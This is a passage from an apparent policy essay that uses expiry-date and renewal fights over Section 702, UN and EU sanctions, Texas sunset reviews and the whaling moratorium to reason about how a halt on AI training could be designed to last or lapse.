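Section 702 lapsed on 12 June, but the agencies kept collecting communications. A transition rule keeps existing orders and directives in force until their own expiry dates. A special court approves the programme for up to a year at a time, and had last done so in March. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that companies must still comply and are still protected from lawsuits. In 2008, after an earlier surveillance law had expired, the same court ruled that it could still enforce directives issued before the expiry.

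The current approval runs until 17 March 2027. After that, the agencies will generally need a separate court order for each target, with evidence that the target is a foreign power or its agent. They had 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), so individual orders could cover only a fraction of them.

The transition rule made voting against an extension much less risky. Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* reports that Jay Clayton, who had since become director of national intelligence, testified in November that the lapse had not substantially reduced the number of foreign communications collected. He still wanted a quick renewal, in case companies began refusing to cooperate. Glenn Gerstell, a former chief lawyer of the National Security Agency, had told McDaniel in June that the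 lapse was clearly not a "horrific risk", though he thought it irresponsible to accept any avoidable risk.

An AI halt could use the same device. If a regulator enforced the halt through one-year orders to individual data centres, orders issued shortly before the law expired could continue for most of another year. That would give legislators time to repair an accidental lapse, but it would also make the expiry date less useful for forcing a decision.

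Supporters of Section 702 now have a second deadline, because the Democrats won both houses in the November elections. Himes and senior Trump officials want the outgoing Congress to renew the law, since the new one would probably add stronger warrant rules, according to Mother Jones' *Privacy advocates push Dems to do something about warrantless surveillance* (2026). Baratta's *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (2026) describes one plan, which is to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill. Members would then have to accept the surveillance power as written or vote against the whole bill, much like Oregon's voters facing a school budget. More than two dozen civil liberties groups have asked Congress to keep the renewal out of any must-pass bill, Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public, Coalition Says Don't Renew* reports. By mid-November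 negotiators had not settled the matter.

### What sunset reviews have closed

Surveillance laws are unusual in how many people watch their expiry dates. Most sunset laws apply to ordinary government agencies. In Texas, which has the best-known system, a commission of ten legislators and two members of the public reviews most agencies about every twelve years. An agency then closes unless the legislature passes a bill to continue it.

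Since 1977 Texas has closed roughly forty agencies outright and about fifty more by moving their work elsewhere. About four in five of the agencies reviewed have continued, often with changes to how they operate. The reviews can still be useful, because an agency may improve in order to survive, but the high survival rate suggests that legislators rarely treat closure as a serious option.

Politicians can also use the threat of closure to push unrelated laws. In 2017 the Texas legislature failed to pass a bill that would have kept the state medical board and several other agencies open. The lieutenant governor, Dan Patrick, had used the bill to force a special session, where he hoped to pass a law on which public bathrooms transgender people could use. The special session kept the agencies open, but the bathroom bill failed. Two years later legislators could not agree on the future of the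 board that licenses plumbers, and the governor kept it open with emergency powers he still held after a hurricane. Few people in either dispute seem to have wanted Texas to stop licensing doctors or plumbers.

About three dozen states adopted sunset laws between 1976 and the early 1980s. By 1990, when Richard Kearney published a survey of their experience, about a dozen of them had repealed or suspended those laws. Reviews took a lot of staff time, and the agencies that closed tended to be small. Congress never enacted the 1976 bill that Romer and Rosenthal analysed.

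Many federal programmes have expiry dates, but those dates often have no effect. The Congressional Budget Office, which analyses the budget for Congress, counted 1,264 authorisations that had expired before the 2024 fiscal year, yet Congress provided about $516 billion that year for activities with expired authorisations. One of the largest was health care for veterans, whose authorisation expired in 1998. House and Senate rules discourage such spending, but members can waive them, and an appropriation is usually enough legal authority to keep a programme running. The default that matters for these programmes is what happens if Congress provides no money, as in states where the government shuts down when legislators miss a budget deadline.

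Continued funding could not keep the chemical programme running in this way, because CISA needed legal power to give orders to private companies. A halt on AI training would need the same kind of power, so if that power expired, continuing to fund the regulator would not make companies stop.

### Information or routine renewal?

Jacob Gersen (2007), in *Temporary Legislation*, argues for expiry dates when legislators face a new risk they do not yet understand, because they can act on early evidence and decide again when they know more. An agency that wants its powers renewed also has a reason to supply the facts. Sofia Ranchordás (2014), in *Constitutional Sunsets and Experimental Legislation*, sees sunset clauses as a way for law to keep up with technology. In her view, they work best when the legislature decides in advance how it will evaluate the law. Both arguments fit AI well, since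 few people can say how dangerous a system two generations ahead will be.

Section 702 provides some support for this. The FBI searched the collected data for information about Americans 119,383 times in 2022, while Congress was preparing for the law's expiry at the end of 2023. The count fell to 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025. The FBI had introduced stricter approval procedures before Congress wrote them into the 2024 law, probably in part because the renewal was approaching.

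But the count depends on what the FBI records as a search. Homeland Security News Wire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, an opinion article, cites press reports that the surveillance court had criticised agencies for using filters to look up Americans without logging the lookups as searches. The court's ruling is still secret, although two senior senators asked the government in April to declassify it. Most members of Congress must decide on renewal without reading the strongest criticism of the programme. Congress had the same problem when it renewed the Patriot Act in 2011. An expiry date gives legislators an occasion to use such information, but they may need a separate law requiring the government to disclose it.

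Rebecca Kysar objects that expiry dates invite lobbying. In *The Sun Also Rises* (2006) and *Lasting Legislation* (2011), she argues that temporary tax breaks let politicians repeatedly collect support from the same beneficiaries. Expiry dates also make the breaks look cheaper than they are, since budget forecasts count only the years until expiry. Congress created a tax credit for corporate research in 1981 and extended it more than a dozen times before making it permanent in 2015. Companies had to lobby for each extension and could not be sure of the credit when planning research that would take several years.

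A current example is the 2015 law that protects companies from lawsuits when they share information about cyber threats. It lapsed during the government shutdown of autumn 2025 and again in early 2026 (Federal News Network, *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December*, 2026). Rand Paul, who now chairs the Senate committee in charge, has blocked a long renewal because he wants changes to protect free speech. Banks, utilities and other industries are lobbying for an extension to 2035 (DiMolfetta, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, 2026). The current extension runs only to 11 December, and companies that have to seek renewal every few months are unlikely to see the process as a careful review.

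In *The Paradox of Counterterrorism Sunset Provisions*, Emily Berman (2013) doubts that end dates restrain security powers as their supporters hope. An end date makes it easier to vote for a drastic power in an emergency, and when the date comes, a legislator who votes against renewal risks being blamed for the next attack. In *Sunset Clauses and Counterterrorism Legislation*, John Ip (2013) likewise finds, across several countries, that renewal debates often involve less scrutiny than people expected.

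The lapses of 2020 and 2026 count against the strongest version of this argument, since they show that renewal was not automatic. But neither lapse came from Congress completing the careful review that some had hoped for and deciding that the powers should end. A president's anger at the FBI helped to stop renewal in 2020, and an appointment helped to stop it in 2026. Reformers in both parties, who had wanted more safeguards for years, also supplied many of the votes against renewal.

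Fear of blame could lead legislators either to renew an AI halt or to let it expire. Few would want to be responsible for letting it lapse after an accident with an AI system, but after several quiet years they might worry more about falling behind China.

### Which measures survive an expiry date

A large majority at adoption is a poor guide to whether a measure will last. The chemical programme lapsed after a vote of 409 to 1, while the research tax credit survived for decades with little public attention. A more promising explanation is that measures survive when an organised group would lose from their expiry and will work to prevent it. If so, powers and subsidies should last longer than restrictions, because companies often gain when a restriction on them ends, while the public it protects is large and poorly organised.

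| Measure | Organised support for renewal | Bill available to carry a renewal | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assault weapons ban | Gun control groups, against a strong gun lobby | None that had to pass | Lapsed in 2004; no replacement |
| Offshore drilling ban | Coastal states and environmental groups, against oil companies | Annual spending bill | Renewed for 26 years; lapsed in 2008 |
| Chemical plant security | CISA and much of the industry | None in the final days | Lapsed in 2023; no replacement |
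| Cyber threat-sharing law | Banks, utilities and other industries | Stopgap spending bills | Lapsed twice; restored each time |
| Patriot Act powers | FBI and Justice Department | A stopgap bill in 2019, none in 2020 | Renewed repeatedly; lapsed in 2020 |
| Section 702 | Intelligence agencies | Possibly the defence bill | Lapsed in 2026; collection continues |

Organised support explains what happened to the assault weapons ban and the research credit, but few of the other cases. The chemical programme lapsed even though its agency and much of the industry it regulated supported it, and Axios (2023) found companies worried by its end. The intelligence agencies could not prevent Section 702 from lapsing, although the government says more than 60 per cent of the president's daily intelligence briefing draws on it.

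The type of bill that carries a renewal seems to matter at least as much. The drilling ban and the threat-sharing law were renewed as small parts of spending bills that Congress had to pass. The chemical programme needed its own vote, which one senator could delay past the deadline. The 1992 amendment that ended American nuclear tests was also part of a spending bill. One weakness of this explanation is that congressional leaders choose what to include in a large bill and probably favour measures that already have powerful supporters. Putting a measure in a spending bill can also fail to protect it if a president is willing to fight over the clause, as happened with the drilling ban.

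An AI halt would have determined opponents and scattered supporters, as the assault weapons ban did. If it were an American law, its supporters could try to renew it through the annual defence bill. An international council usually has no bill that all its members need to pass. A treaty could do something similar by tying renewal of the halt to a benefit that members want to keep, such as access to advanced chips. Members who opposed the halt would then lose that benefit if the halt expired, although they could still try to negotiate access to the chips separately.

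## Sanctions at the United Nations and the European Union

Rand Paul could only delay the vote on chemical plant security, and his delay defeated the measure only because there was a deadline. On the UN Security Council, any permanent member can veto the renewal of a measure that is due to expire, or the removal of one that has no end date.

The UN Security Council can order every UN member to stop trading with a country or to freeze its leaders' money. Five of its fifteen members are permanent (Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States), and the General Assembly elects the other ten to two-year terms. A substantive decision needs nine votes in favour and fails if any permanent member votes against it. An abstention by a permanent member does not block it.

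Lifting a sanction is also a substantive decision. If one permanent member insists on keeping sanctions and another insists on ending them, the Council can neither renew nor lift them, whatever the other thirteen members think. The deadlock range is then as wide as on a five-member council that must decide unanimously.

### The embargo on Iraq

Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990. Four days later the UN Security Council adopted resolution 661, which banned almost all trade with Iraq except in medicine and, in humanitarian circumstances, food. It aimed to get Iraq out of Kuwait and restore the Kuwaiti government. An American-led coalition did both by force in February 1991, but the embargo had no end date and stayed in place.

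Resolution 687, adopted that April, set new conditions for lifting the embargo. The ban on buying Iraqi goods, chiefly oil, would end once the Council had approved a compensation scheme for the war's victims and agreed that Iraq had given up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and its longer-range missiles. The test for easing the ban on selling goods to Iraq was vaguer. Every sixty days, the Council would review the Iraqi government's "policies and practices" and consider whether to ease the ban.

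UN inspectors reported on the weapons, but only the Council could decide that Iraq had complied, so either the United States or Britain could veto that decision. Within weeks of resolution 687, the first Bush administration said it would not agree to lift sanctions while Saddam Hussein remained in power, and the Clinton administration took much the same position. Neither resolution made his departure a condition for lifting them. By the mid-1990s France and Russia wanted to reward Iraq for partial disarmament, but they could not do so over an American veto.

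American policy gave Iraq less reason to cooperate, but Iraq had also given good grounds for distrust by hiding its biological weapons programme from inspectors until 1995. After the 2003 invasion, American investigators concluded that Iraq had secretly destroyed its undeclared chemical and biological weapons in 1991, without keeping records that could prove it. Iraq had therefore met much of the main condition twelve years before the embargo ended, but could not show that it had. A halt that lasts until the parties agree that AI is safe would set an even harder test, because inspectors would have no stockpile to count.

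The Council held the sixty-day reviews for years without agreeing on any change. It stopped holding them in 1998 because Iraq had stopped cooperating with the inspectors.

### The cost of the embargo, and the argument over measuring it

Before the embargo, Iraq imported most of its food and paid for it with oil. In 1991 the Council offered to let it sell a limited amount of oil for humanitarian supplies, but Iraq rejected the terms as a breach of its sovereignty. The two sides eventually agreed on the Oil-for-Food Programme, and exports began in December 1996. The Council had to renew the programme about every six months, while the embargo needed no renewal. A committee of all fifteen Council members also vetted Iraq's imports, and any member could put a contract on hold. The United States placed nearly all the holds, which covered more than $5 billion of goods by 2002.

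Estimates of how many Iraqi children died became central to the campaign against sanctions. A 1995 survey for the UN's food agency led to an estimate of 567,000 deaths, but one of its authors withdrew the result two years later, after repeat interviews failed to confirm many of the deaths. In 1999 a larger survey by UNICEF and the Iraqi government found that mortality among children under five in government-held areas had risen from 56 per 1,000 births in the late 1980s to 131 in the late 1990s. UNICEF calculated that half a million fewer children would have died between 1991 and 1998 if the improvement of the 1980s had continued.

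Several surveys after Saddam's fall found no such increase. Dyson and Cetorelli (2017), in *Changing views on child mortality and economic sanctions in Iraq*, concluded that his government had rigged the 1999 figures. The embargo still did great harm, because incomes collapsed and most families came to depend on government rations. But the Council spent years debating whether to ease the embargo using figures from a government that wanted it lifted. A council reviewing an AI halt could have the same problem if its evidence about the halt's harm came mainly from the companies it had stopped.

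### How the embargo ended

Governments that could not get the embargo lifted began to ignore it. Jordan and Turkey bought Iraqi oil outside the UN programme, with the US government's knowledge, and Syria joined them in 2000. Russian, French and Arab aircraft flew to Baghdad that autumn, some without waiting for the Council's permission. A later inquiry led by Paul Volcker, a former head of the US central bank, put Iraq's illegal income at almost $13 billion, most of it from smuggled oil.

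African states used the same method more openly against the sanctions on Libya. The Council had imposed these in 1992, also without an end date, to make Libya hand over two suspects in the bombing of an American airliner over Lockerbie. In June 1998 the Organisation of African Unity announced that its members would stop observing most of the sanctions from September unless Britain and the United States accepted a trial in a neutral country. Both governments agreed in August, after refusing for years. The African states had no veto, but they could weaken the sanctions by not applying them.

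In December 1999, the Council offered Iraq a compromise in Resolution 1284. It would suspend the embargo for 120 days at a time if Iraq cooperated with a new team of inspectors, and the embargo would return if the Council failed to renew a suspension. This was like the temporary permission that bloc A could accept in the two-period example, because Washington would have kept its power to restore sanctions. Iraq refused, partly because it wanted the embargo lifted for good. China, France and Russia had abstained on the resolution, which gave Iraq some hope of better terms.

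The Council lifted the trade embargo on 22 May 2003, in resolution 1483, after the United States and Britain had invaded Iraq and overthrown its government. It never decided that Iraq had met the conditions set in 1991.

The embargo helped contain Iraq. It denied Saddam most of his oil revenue for years and made it hard for him to buy military equipment, and investigators found that he had not rebuilt his weapons programmes. If the embargo had needed renewal every year, France, Russia or China could have ended it before inspectors uncovered the biological programme. The argument against the standing rule is that even full compliance could not guarantee Iraq relief, so the embargo offered little reward for disarming.

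### Caron and the reverse veto

Three years into the embargo, the legal scholar David Caron (1993) called this problem the reverse veto in *The Legitimacy of the Collective Authority of the Security Council*. A reverse veto keeps the Council acting in the name of all its members after most of them have changed their minds, whereas an ordinary veto stops it from acting. Caron thought this damaged the Council's legitimacy. The reverse veto can also make states wary of approving the next measure, much as the middle player in Dziuda and Loeper's model avoids a halt it might be unable to remove.

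One of Caron's remedies is a time limit, which stops a single permanent member from keeping sanctions in force but lets any permanent member end them by vetoing their renewal. Caron's other remedy, a modified voting clause, does not give them that power. The Council would write a different voting rule for ending the sanctions into the original resolution, so that one permanent member could not keep them in force.

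If the clause allowed any nine members to end the sanctions, with no veto, the sanctions would continue as long as seven of the fifteen members supported them, because the other eight could not reach nine votes. Neither the United States nor Russia could decide the matter alone. A government might object that the Council cannot waive the UN Charter's requirement that the permanent members agree to substantive decisions. Supporters of the clause could reply that the permanent members had already agreed to let nine members end the measure when they let the original resolution pass.

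The Council has not adopted this idea for its sanctions, probably because a permanent member that cares enough to propose sanctions also wants to control when they end. The Charter would not be an obstacle for an AI treaty, so its negotiators could set different thresholds for starting and ending a halt before any member knew which side of the later vote it would be on.

### The turn to time limits

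By 2000, most Security Council members wanted to avoid more sanctions with no end date, like those on Iraq. On 17 May that year, five days after Ethiopia launched a new offensive against Eritrea, the Council banned arms sales to both countries for twelve months. Fighting stopped in June, and the two governments signed a peace agreement in December. The embargo expired in May 2001 without a vote to lift it.

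Over the next year, the Security Council set time limits of twelve to eighteen months on several sanctions, including those on Sierra Leone's diamonds, Afghanistan's Taliban government and Liberia. A working group set up in 2000 could not agree to make time limits a general rule, but they became common practice.

The arms embargo on Ethiopia and Eritrea had an expiry date, after which both could buy weapons again, and it came long before they had settled their border. In 2002 an international commission awarded the disputed town of Badme to Eritrea, and Ethiopia refused to hand it over. The Security Council no longer had an arms embargo to offer to lift in return for compliance, and imposing a new one would have required nine votes and no veto.

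Regular renewal also leaves a measure exposed to small changes in support. In May 2025 the Security Council renewed its sanctions on South Sudan with nine votes, the minimum needed to keep them from lapsing, while the other six members, including Russia and China, abstained.

In August 2023, a Russian veto ended time-limited travel bans and asset freezes on eight people accused of obstructing peace in Mali. Mali's military government, which was employing Russian mercenaries, wanted the sanctions lifted. Thirteen Security Council members voted to renew the sanctions and the panel of experts that monitored them, China abstained and Russia voted against. Russia offered to renew the sanctions for one last year if the panel closed immediately, but no other member voted for this. The sanctions and the panel both expired.

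Under Resolution 2231 of 2015, on Iran's nuclear programme, if a party to the nuclear deal complained, earlier sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany complained in August 2025. The Council did not vote to keep the sanctions lifted, so they returned that September.

### North Korea: the monitors leave and the sanctions stay

Seven months after the Mali vote, the Council divided in the same way over North Korea, but this time the sanctions survived. The Council had imposed them in 2006 through resolution 1718, after North Korea's first nuclear test, with no end date. In 2009 it added a panel of experts to investigate violations. The panel's mandate lasted only a year at a time, and for fourteen years the Council renewed it unanimously.

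The panel's mandate was due to expire on 30 April 2024. Security Council Report's *DPRK (North Korea): Vote on Panel of Experts Mandate Renewal* (2024) describes a month of negotiation over an American draft. China wanted the panel to produce fewer reports and a committee of Council members to endorse them before the Council saw them. Russia wanted the sanctions themselves to expire unless the Council renewed them every year. The United States accepted some of China's requests and added a sentence saying that the Council was prepared to review the sanctions by April 2025. Under this weak review clause, the sanctions would still have continued unless the Council voted to end them.

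When the Council met on 28 March, Russia forced a vote on the agenda. The veto does not apply to procedural votes, so the meeting went ahead. The renewal then received thirteen votes in favour, with China abstaining, but Russia vetoed it, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Extend Mandate for Expert Panel Assisting Sanctions Committee*.

Russia argued that the sanctions had failed to change North Korea's behaviour while burdening its people, and that the panel recycled newspaper headlines and poor-quality photographs for the West's benefit. It also claimed that only North Korea faced open-ended sanctions, which was an exaggeration because the Council's sanctions on al-Qaida and Islamic State also have no end date. China's delegate said that sanctions "should not be set in stone or be indefinite".

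The American delegate said Russia cast the veto because the panel had begun reporting on Russia's own violations. Several governments accused Russia of buying North Korean weapons for its war in Ukraine, and South Korea compared the veto to destroying a security camera to avoid being caught. Self-interest is the more convincing motive, given the timing. But Russia still had a fair point, because the sanctions contained no date or procedure that would force the Council to reconsider them.

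The Council kept negotiating through April, when Russia offered to extend the panel's mandate on its own terms, but NK News reported that the talks failed and the panel closed. Accepting Russia's demand for a yearly expiry date on the sanctions would have been a poor trade. The other members would have kept the investigators for another year, but Russia could have ended every sanction on North Korea the following spring by voting against renewal.

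| | Mali, August 2023 | North Korea, March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Vote on renewal | 13 for, Russia against, China abstaining | 13 for, Russia against, China abstaining |
| Did the sanctions have an end date? | Yes | No |
| Did the panel have an end date? | Yes | Yes |
| What the veto ended | The sanctions and the panel | The panel |

The comparison is unusually close because the same government cast the veto and the votes were identical. But North Korea's weapons matter far more to the United States than eight names in Mali did, so the United States might have offered Russia more to keep the North Korea sanctions if they had been at risk. It did not have to offer anything under the existing rules.

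### What the sanctions are worth without the panel

Limits can outlast the inspections that verify them, as they did under New START. North Korea was already evading the sanctions when the panel closed, sometimes with Russian help. *Russia's Veto* (2024), from the Washington think tank CSIS, argued that Russia had stopped complying with resolutions it had once voted for and was blocking new ones that would respond to missile tests. The veto could not remove the sanctions, but it could stop the Council from adding to them. A standing AI halt could become outdated in the same way. If it covered only training runs above a fixed size and researchers then learned to build dangerous systems with less computing power, any member with a veto could stop the council from lowering the limit.

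In October 2024, eleven governments, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, set up a replacement outside the UN, the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team. In September 2026, it published a report on North Koreans who work abroad and hand over nearly all their wages to their government. The Council banned such work in 2017 and told all countries to send the workers home by 2019. According to the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Joint Statement of the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team*, at least 17 countries are suspected of still hosting them. The workers earned between $450 million and $800 million for North Korea in 2025.

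In *The DPRK's Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026), the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team estimates that between 35,600 and 101,280 North Koreans work abroad, almost all in China and Russia. The upper estimate is nearly three times the lower one, which shows how little the monitors can find out in countries that do not cooperate with them. The team relies on information from its members and on public sources, and says it cannot independently verify every media report it uses. It warned 35 countries before publication and invited them to respond.

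The old panel also struggled to get information from Beijing and Moscow, but it included Chinese and Russian experts and reported to a Council on which both countries sat. The new team consists of the United States and its allies, which makes its findings easier for other governments to dismiss. The eleven governments have asked the Council to bring the panel back, but Russia, which was able to close the panel alone, can also block its return.

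The designers of an AI halt could avoid this result by giving the inspectors the same default as the halt. If the halt continues until a vote lifts it, the inspectors' mandate and budget should too. In 2024 Malta's delegate argued that the Council should keep disputes about sanctions separate from the panel's renewal. But the panel had to be renewed every year and the sanctions did not, so Russia could threaten only the panel.

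### Unanimous renewal in the European Union

The European Union's sanctions on Russia began in 2014 and grew rapidly after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Until recently, all the main measures lapsed after six months unless the 27 governments renewed them, and a single government could block renewal by voting no. The economic sanctions, which restrict trade, finance and energy, came up for renewal on different dates from the list of people and companies under asset freezes and travel bans, so the EU faced four deadlines a year.

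The sanctions survived more than ten years of these deadlines because the governments that threatened to block renewal mostly wanted something in return for their vote. In January 2025 Hungary's prime minister, Viktor Orbán, held up renewal of the economic sanctions until the European Commission, the EU's executive, issued a statement on energy security. That March the EU took several people off its sanctions list after Hungary objected. In March 2026 Hungary and Slovakia asked the EU to remove some Russian oligarchs. The Greek news site Liberal.gr reported that the EU renewed the list after removing five dead people and two living ones, one of them the Dutch oil trader Niels Troost.

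Russia let the Mali sanctions lapse because it wanted them gone. Hungary had more to lose from ending the EU's sanctions, since Orbán would have given up his bargaining leverage and angered the 26 governments on which Hungary depended for funds and trade. By threatening to end the sanctions every six months and then giving way, he could ask for something new each time. A sunset halt on AI might survive under unanimity for the same reason, with occasional exemptions granted to keep it in place, provided that no member preferred ending it to anything the others could offer.

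### A freeze without a six-monthly vote

The largest sum at stake was the money of Russia's central bank, which the EU had frozen in 2022. It was worth about $247 billion, according to NV's *EU tightens grip on frozen Russian assets, bypassing Hungary* (2025). In late 2025 EU leaders were considering using these assets to back a large loan to Ukraine. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) explains that they feared one government might veto the next renewal, which would have forced the EU to return the assets to Russia. Belgium, where most of the money was held, might then have had to cover the loss.

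On 12 December 2025, the EU banned any transfer of the assets back to Russia, this time without an end date. It used Article 122 of one of its founding treaties, which allows emergency measures in response to economic difficulties. Such measures need only a qualified majority, which is at least 15 of the 27 governments, representing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. Hungary and Slovakia voted against the ban but were outvoted.

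The EU had to present its freeze on Russia's reserves as economic policy. The measure, the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2025/2600* (2025), argues that if Russia got the money back, it could spend more on sabotage, cyberattacks and other hostile acts inside the EU, which would damage the economy directly. It also argues that Russia could fight for longer in Ukraine, which would prolong uncertainty and oblige European governments to spend more on Ukraine's defence and on refugees. The regulation adds that the war had already left growth in the typical member state 1.9 percentage points a year below forecast in 2022 and 2023.

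The regulation calls the ban temporary, and Mayer Brown's summary is that it applies "temporarily, but indefinitely". It is to end when three conditions are met:

- Russia has stopped its war against Ukraine.
- Russia has paid enough reparations for Ukraine to rebuild without economic harm to the EU.
- Russia's actions in the war no longer pose a serious risk of severe difficulties to the EU economy.

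As with Iraq, the conditions matter less than who decides whether Russia has met them. The Commission must review the ban by 31 December 2026 and every year thereafter, but the reviews do not end it. To wind it down, the Commission must propose an amendment and a qualified majority must approve it. One government could previously have released the money by refusing to renew the freeze, but now at least fifteen would have to vote for its release, and only after the Commission had proposed it. The Commission is in a similar position to Romer and Rosenthal's school board, except that it can keep the default by proposing nothing.

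The wording leaves it unclear whether the ban would end automatically. The ban "shall cease to apply" when the conditions are met, but the EU shall also amend the regulation to end it. If Russia claimed to have met all three conditions and the Commission disagreed, Russia's lawyers could argue that the ban had already ended.

### The legal objections

Orbán called the decision unlawful and promised to do everything in his power "to restore a lawful order", according to Ratopati's *EU bans transfer of Russian central bank assets back to Russia*. He had the most to lose from it of any leader, but independent lawyers raised a similar objection. Verfassungsblog's *From Security to Economics* (2025) argues that the freeze is still mainly foreign policy, for which the treaties require unanimity, so the EU exceeded its powers. Days after the freeze, EU leaders dropped the plan for a loan backed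 directly by the assets and agreed to borrow €90 billion for Ukraine instead. Verfassungsblog warns that the frozen assets also secure this loan, so a successful legal challenge could weaken it.

The EU has used Article 122 broadly before. A study by the Swedish research institute SIEPS (2025) compares earlier schemes under the article, which provided loans during the euro crisis, the pandemic and the recent build-up in defence. Those were plainly economic measures, whereas this regulation replaced a foreign policy decision that the EU had taken by unanimous vote every six months since 2022. The economic harm cited in the regulation is real, but a war on the EU's border affects the economy in so many ways that the same argument could justify moving much of EU foreign policy to majority voting.

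The decision therefore got around the veto but somewhat weakened the rule that had persuaded governments to accept common sanctions. States considering an AI treaty would notice this precedent. A government that joined a halt because it could veto each renewal would want to know whether the other members could later declare an emergency and extend the halt without its consent.

### Fewer deadlines in 2026

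The December decision covered only the central bank's assets. The other sanctions still needed unanimous renewal. After a change of government in Hungary, EU leaders agreed in June 2026 to renew the economic sanctions for twelve months instead of six. Tageblatt's *EU verlängert Russland-Sanktionen erstmals um zwölf Monate* (2026) noted that the half-yearly votes had given governments critical of the sanctions room for blackmail. The Brussels Times' *EU extends Russian sanctions until 2027, cementing stance on Ukraine invasion* (2026) reports that the new end date is 31 July 2027.

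The EU also wanted to renew its sanctions list for a year. Slovakia refused in early September, insisting on six months and the removal of several names, according to Censor.NET's *European Union fails to extend sanctions against Russia for one year* (2026). France then joined Slovakia in asking the EU to remove Alisher Usmanov, a metals billionaire. The list covered nearly 3,000 people and companies and was due to expire on 15 September. With a day left, ambassadors extended it by seven days, according to The Straits Times' *EU envoys extend Russia sanctions by seven days to debate six-month renewal* (2026). It was the first such delay since the 2022 invasion, and the other 25 governments opposed removing Usmanov, according to Yeni Şafak's *EU extends Russia sanctions talks over Usmanov delisting dispute*.

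France, one of Ukraine's main supporters, did not object to the sanctions as a whole but cited a national security matter. ERR's *EL pikendas vaidluste tõttu Vene sanktsioonide kehtivust ainult seitsme päeva võrra* (2026), from Estonia's public broadcaster, relays a Financial Times report that Azerbaijan would free several French prisoners if all 27 governments agreed to ease the sanctions on Usmanov. If that report is right, a government outside the EU used the six-monthly renewal vote to seek a concession, as could anyone able to put pressure on a single member.

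On 22 September, the day the extension ran out, EU ambassadors agreed to remove Usmanov and another businessman, Mikhail Fridman, from the sanctions list and to extend the remaining listings for 36 months, according to The Brussels Times' *EU members extend Russia sanctions but delist two oligarchs* (2026). The article names France and Luxembourg as the governments that had asked for the removals. The agreement then went to a written procedure for formal approval.

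| EU measure against Russia | Earlier rule | Rule after the decisions of 2025–26 | Next date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central-bank assets | Six months, unanimous renewal | No end date; qualified majority to lift | Review by 31 December 2026 |
| Economic sanctions | Six months, unanimous renewal | Twelve months, unanimous renewal | 31 July 2027 |
| People and companies | Six months, unanimous renewal | 36 months, unanimous renewal, as ambassadors agreed | September 2029 |

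Latvia had objected strongly to removing the two men, and because the decision required unanimity, it could block the deal just as France could. But if Latvia had voted no and the list had expired, all the listings would have ended, which Latvia wanted less than any other government did. Belgium abstained, and Latvia reportedly planned to do the same. Under EU rules, abstentions do not prevent a unanimous decision. If the listings had been permanent, France would have needed Latvia's agreement to remove Usmanov, and Latvia could have refused without putting the other listings at risk.

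## Two standing halts: commercial whaling and Antarctic mining

No single member of the International Whaling Commission has a reverse veto, but a little over a quarter of those voting can keep the commission's ban on commercial whaling in force. The commission, which now has 89 member governments, regulates whaling under a 1946 convention. Its rules on catches, seasons and hunting grounds are in an annex called the Schedule. Changing the Schedule requires three quarters of the votes cast, not counting abstentions.

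On 23 July 1982 the commission voted to stop commercial whaling by 25 to 7, with 5 abstentions. The ban needed three quarters of the 32 votes cast for or against, which is 24, so it passed with one vote to spare. EBSCO's *International Whaling Ban Goes into Effect* notes that eight members still had whaling industries and strongly objected. Many of the ban's supporters had no whalers, and several had joined the commission only in the previous few years.

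### A review clause that sounded like an end date

The International Whaling Commission's *Amendments to the Schedule of the International Convention* set commercial catch limits at zero for the 1985/86 season on the open sea and the 1986 season on the coasts, "and thereafter", which made the halt a standing one. The text does not use the word "moratorium". Under the amendment, the commission was also to assess the ban's effect on whale stocks by 1990 and "consider modification of this provision".

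The commission therefore had to consider other limits, but setting one would again take three quarters of the votes, so a quarter of the members could keep the limit at zero whatever the assessment found. Supporters of whaling still regard the 1990 deadline as a broken promise. In 2024 Antigua and Barbuda told the commission that the ban was meant to be temporary and that the promised review had never been completed, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 23–27 September 2024* (2024). The text did include a promise of a review, but it had no provision for ending the ban if the review was late or found plenty of whales.

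The commission's Scientific Committee completed much of the scientific work. It assessed stocks one by one, and in 1990 the commission looked at the first results and left the zero catch limits in place. The committee also spent over eight years on a method for setting safe catch limits, the Revised Management Procedure, according to the International Whaling Commission's *The 'moratorium'*.

The procedure needs only estimates of a stock's current size and records of past catches. It allows no catch from a stock that seems to be below 54 per cent of its original size. If a new survey is overdue, the permitted catch falls in steps to zero. The committee tested the procedure in 100-year simulations of whale populations, with deliberate errors in the data, to check that it would not wipe out a stock even if the scientists were badly wrong.

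The commission accepted a draft of the procedure in 1992, according to the International Whaling Commission's *Resolution 1994-5* (1994). A year later the commission declined to adopt the finished version, and the committee's chairman, Philip Hammond, resigned, complaining that the commission had treated unanimous scientific advice with contempt. The commission accepted the procedure in 1994 but has never used it to set a catch limit, because it had also decided that it must first have a system for inspecting whalers.

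Six years later the International Whaling Commission's *Resolution on the Revised Management Scheme* (2000) listed three unfinished tasks:

- a system of observers and inspections
- arrangements to keep total catches within the limits
- the addition of the whole scheme to the Schedule

The last of these alone required a three-quarters majority. In 2007 the commission recognised that its negotiations had reached an impasse.

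Soviet fleets had killed about 180,000 whales after the Second World War without reporting them, so there were good reasons to insist on inspection. But governments that opposed whaling on principle had little reason to finish a scheme that would remove one of their best arguments. A halt on AI that lasts until safety rules are ready would give its strongest supporters the same reason to keep finding gaps in the rules.

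### Votes since the ban

The ban's opponents have never come near three quarters of the votes, though they once had a majority. In 2006 the commission adopted a declaration that called the moratorium "no longer necessary" by 33 votes to 32, according to Scoop's *Japan seize majority at whaling commission*, a statement from anti-whaling campaigners. A declaration needs only a simple majority and does not change the Schedule. To set new catch limits, the ban's opponents would have needed 49 of the 65 votes.

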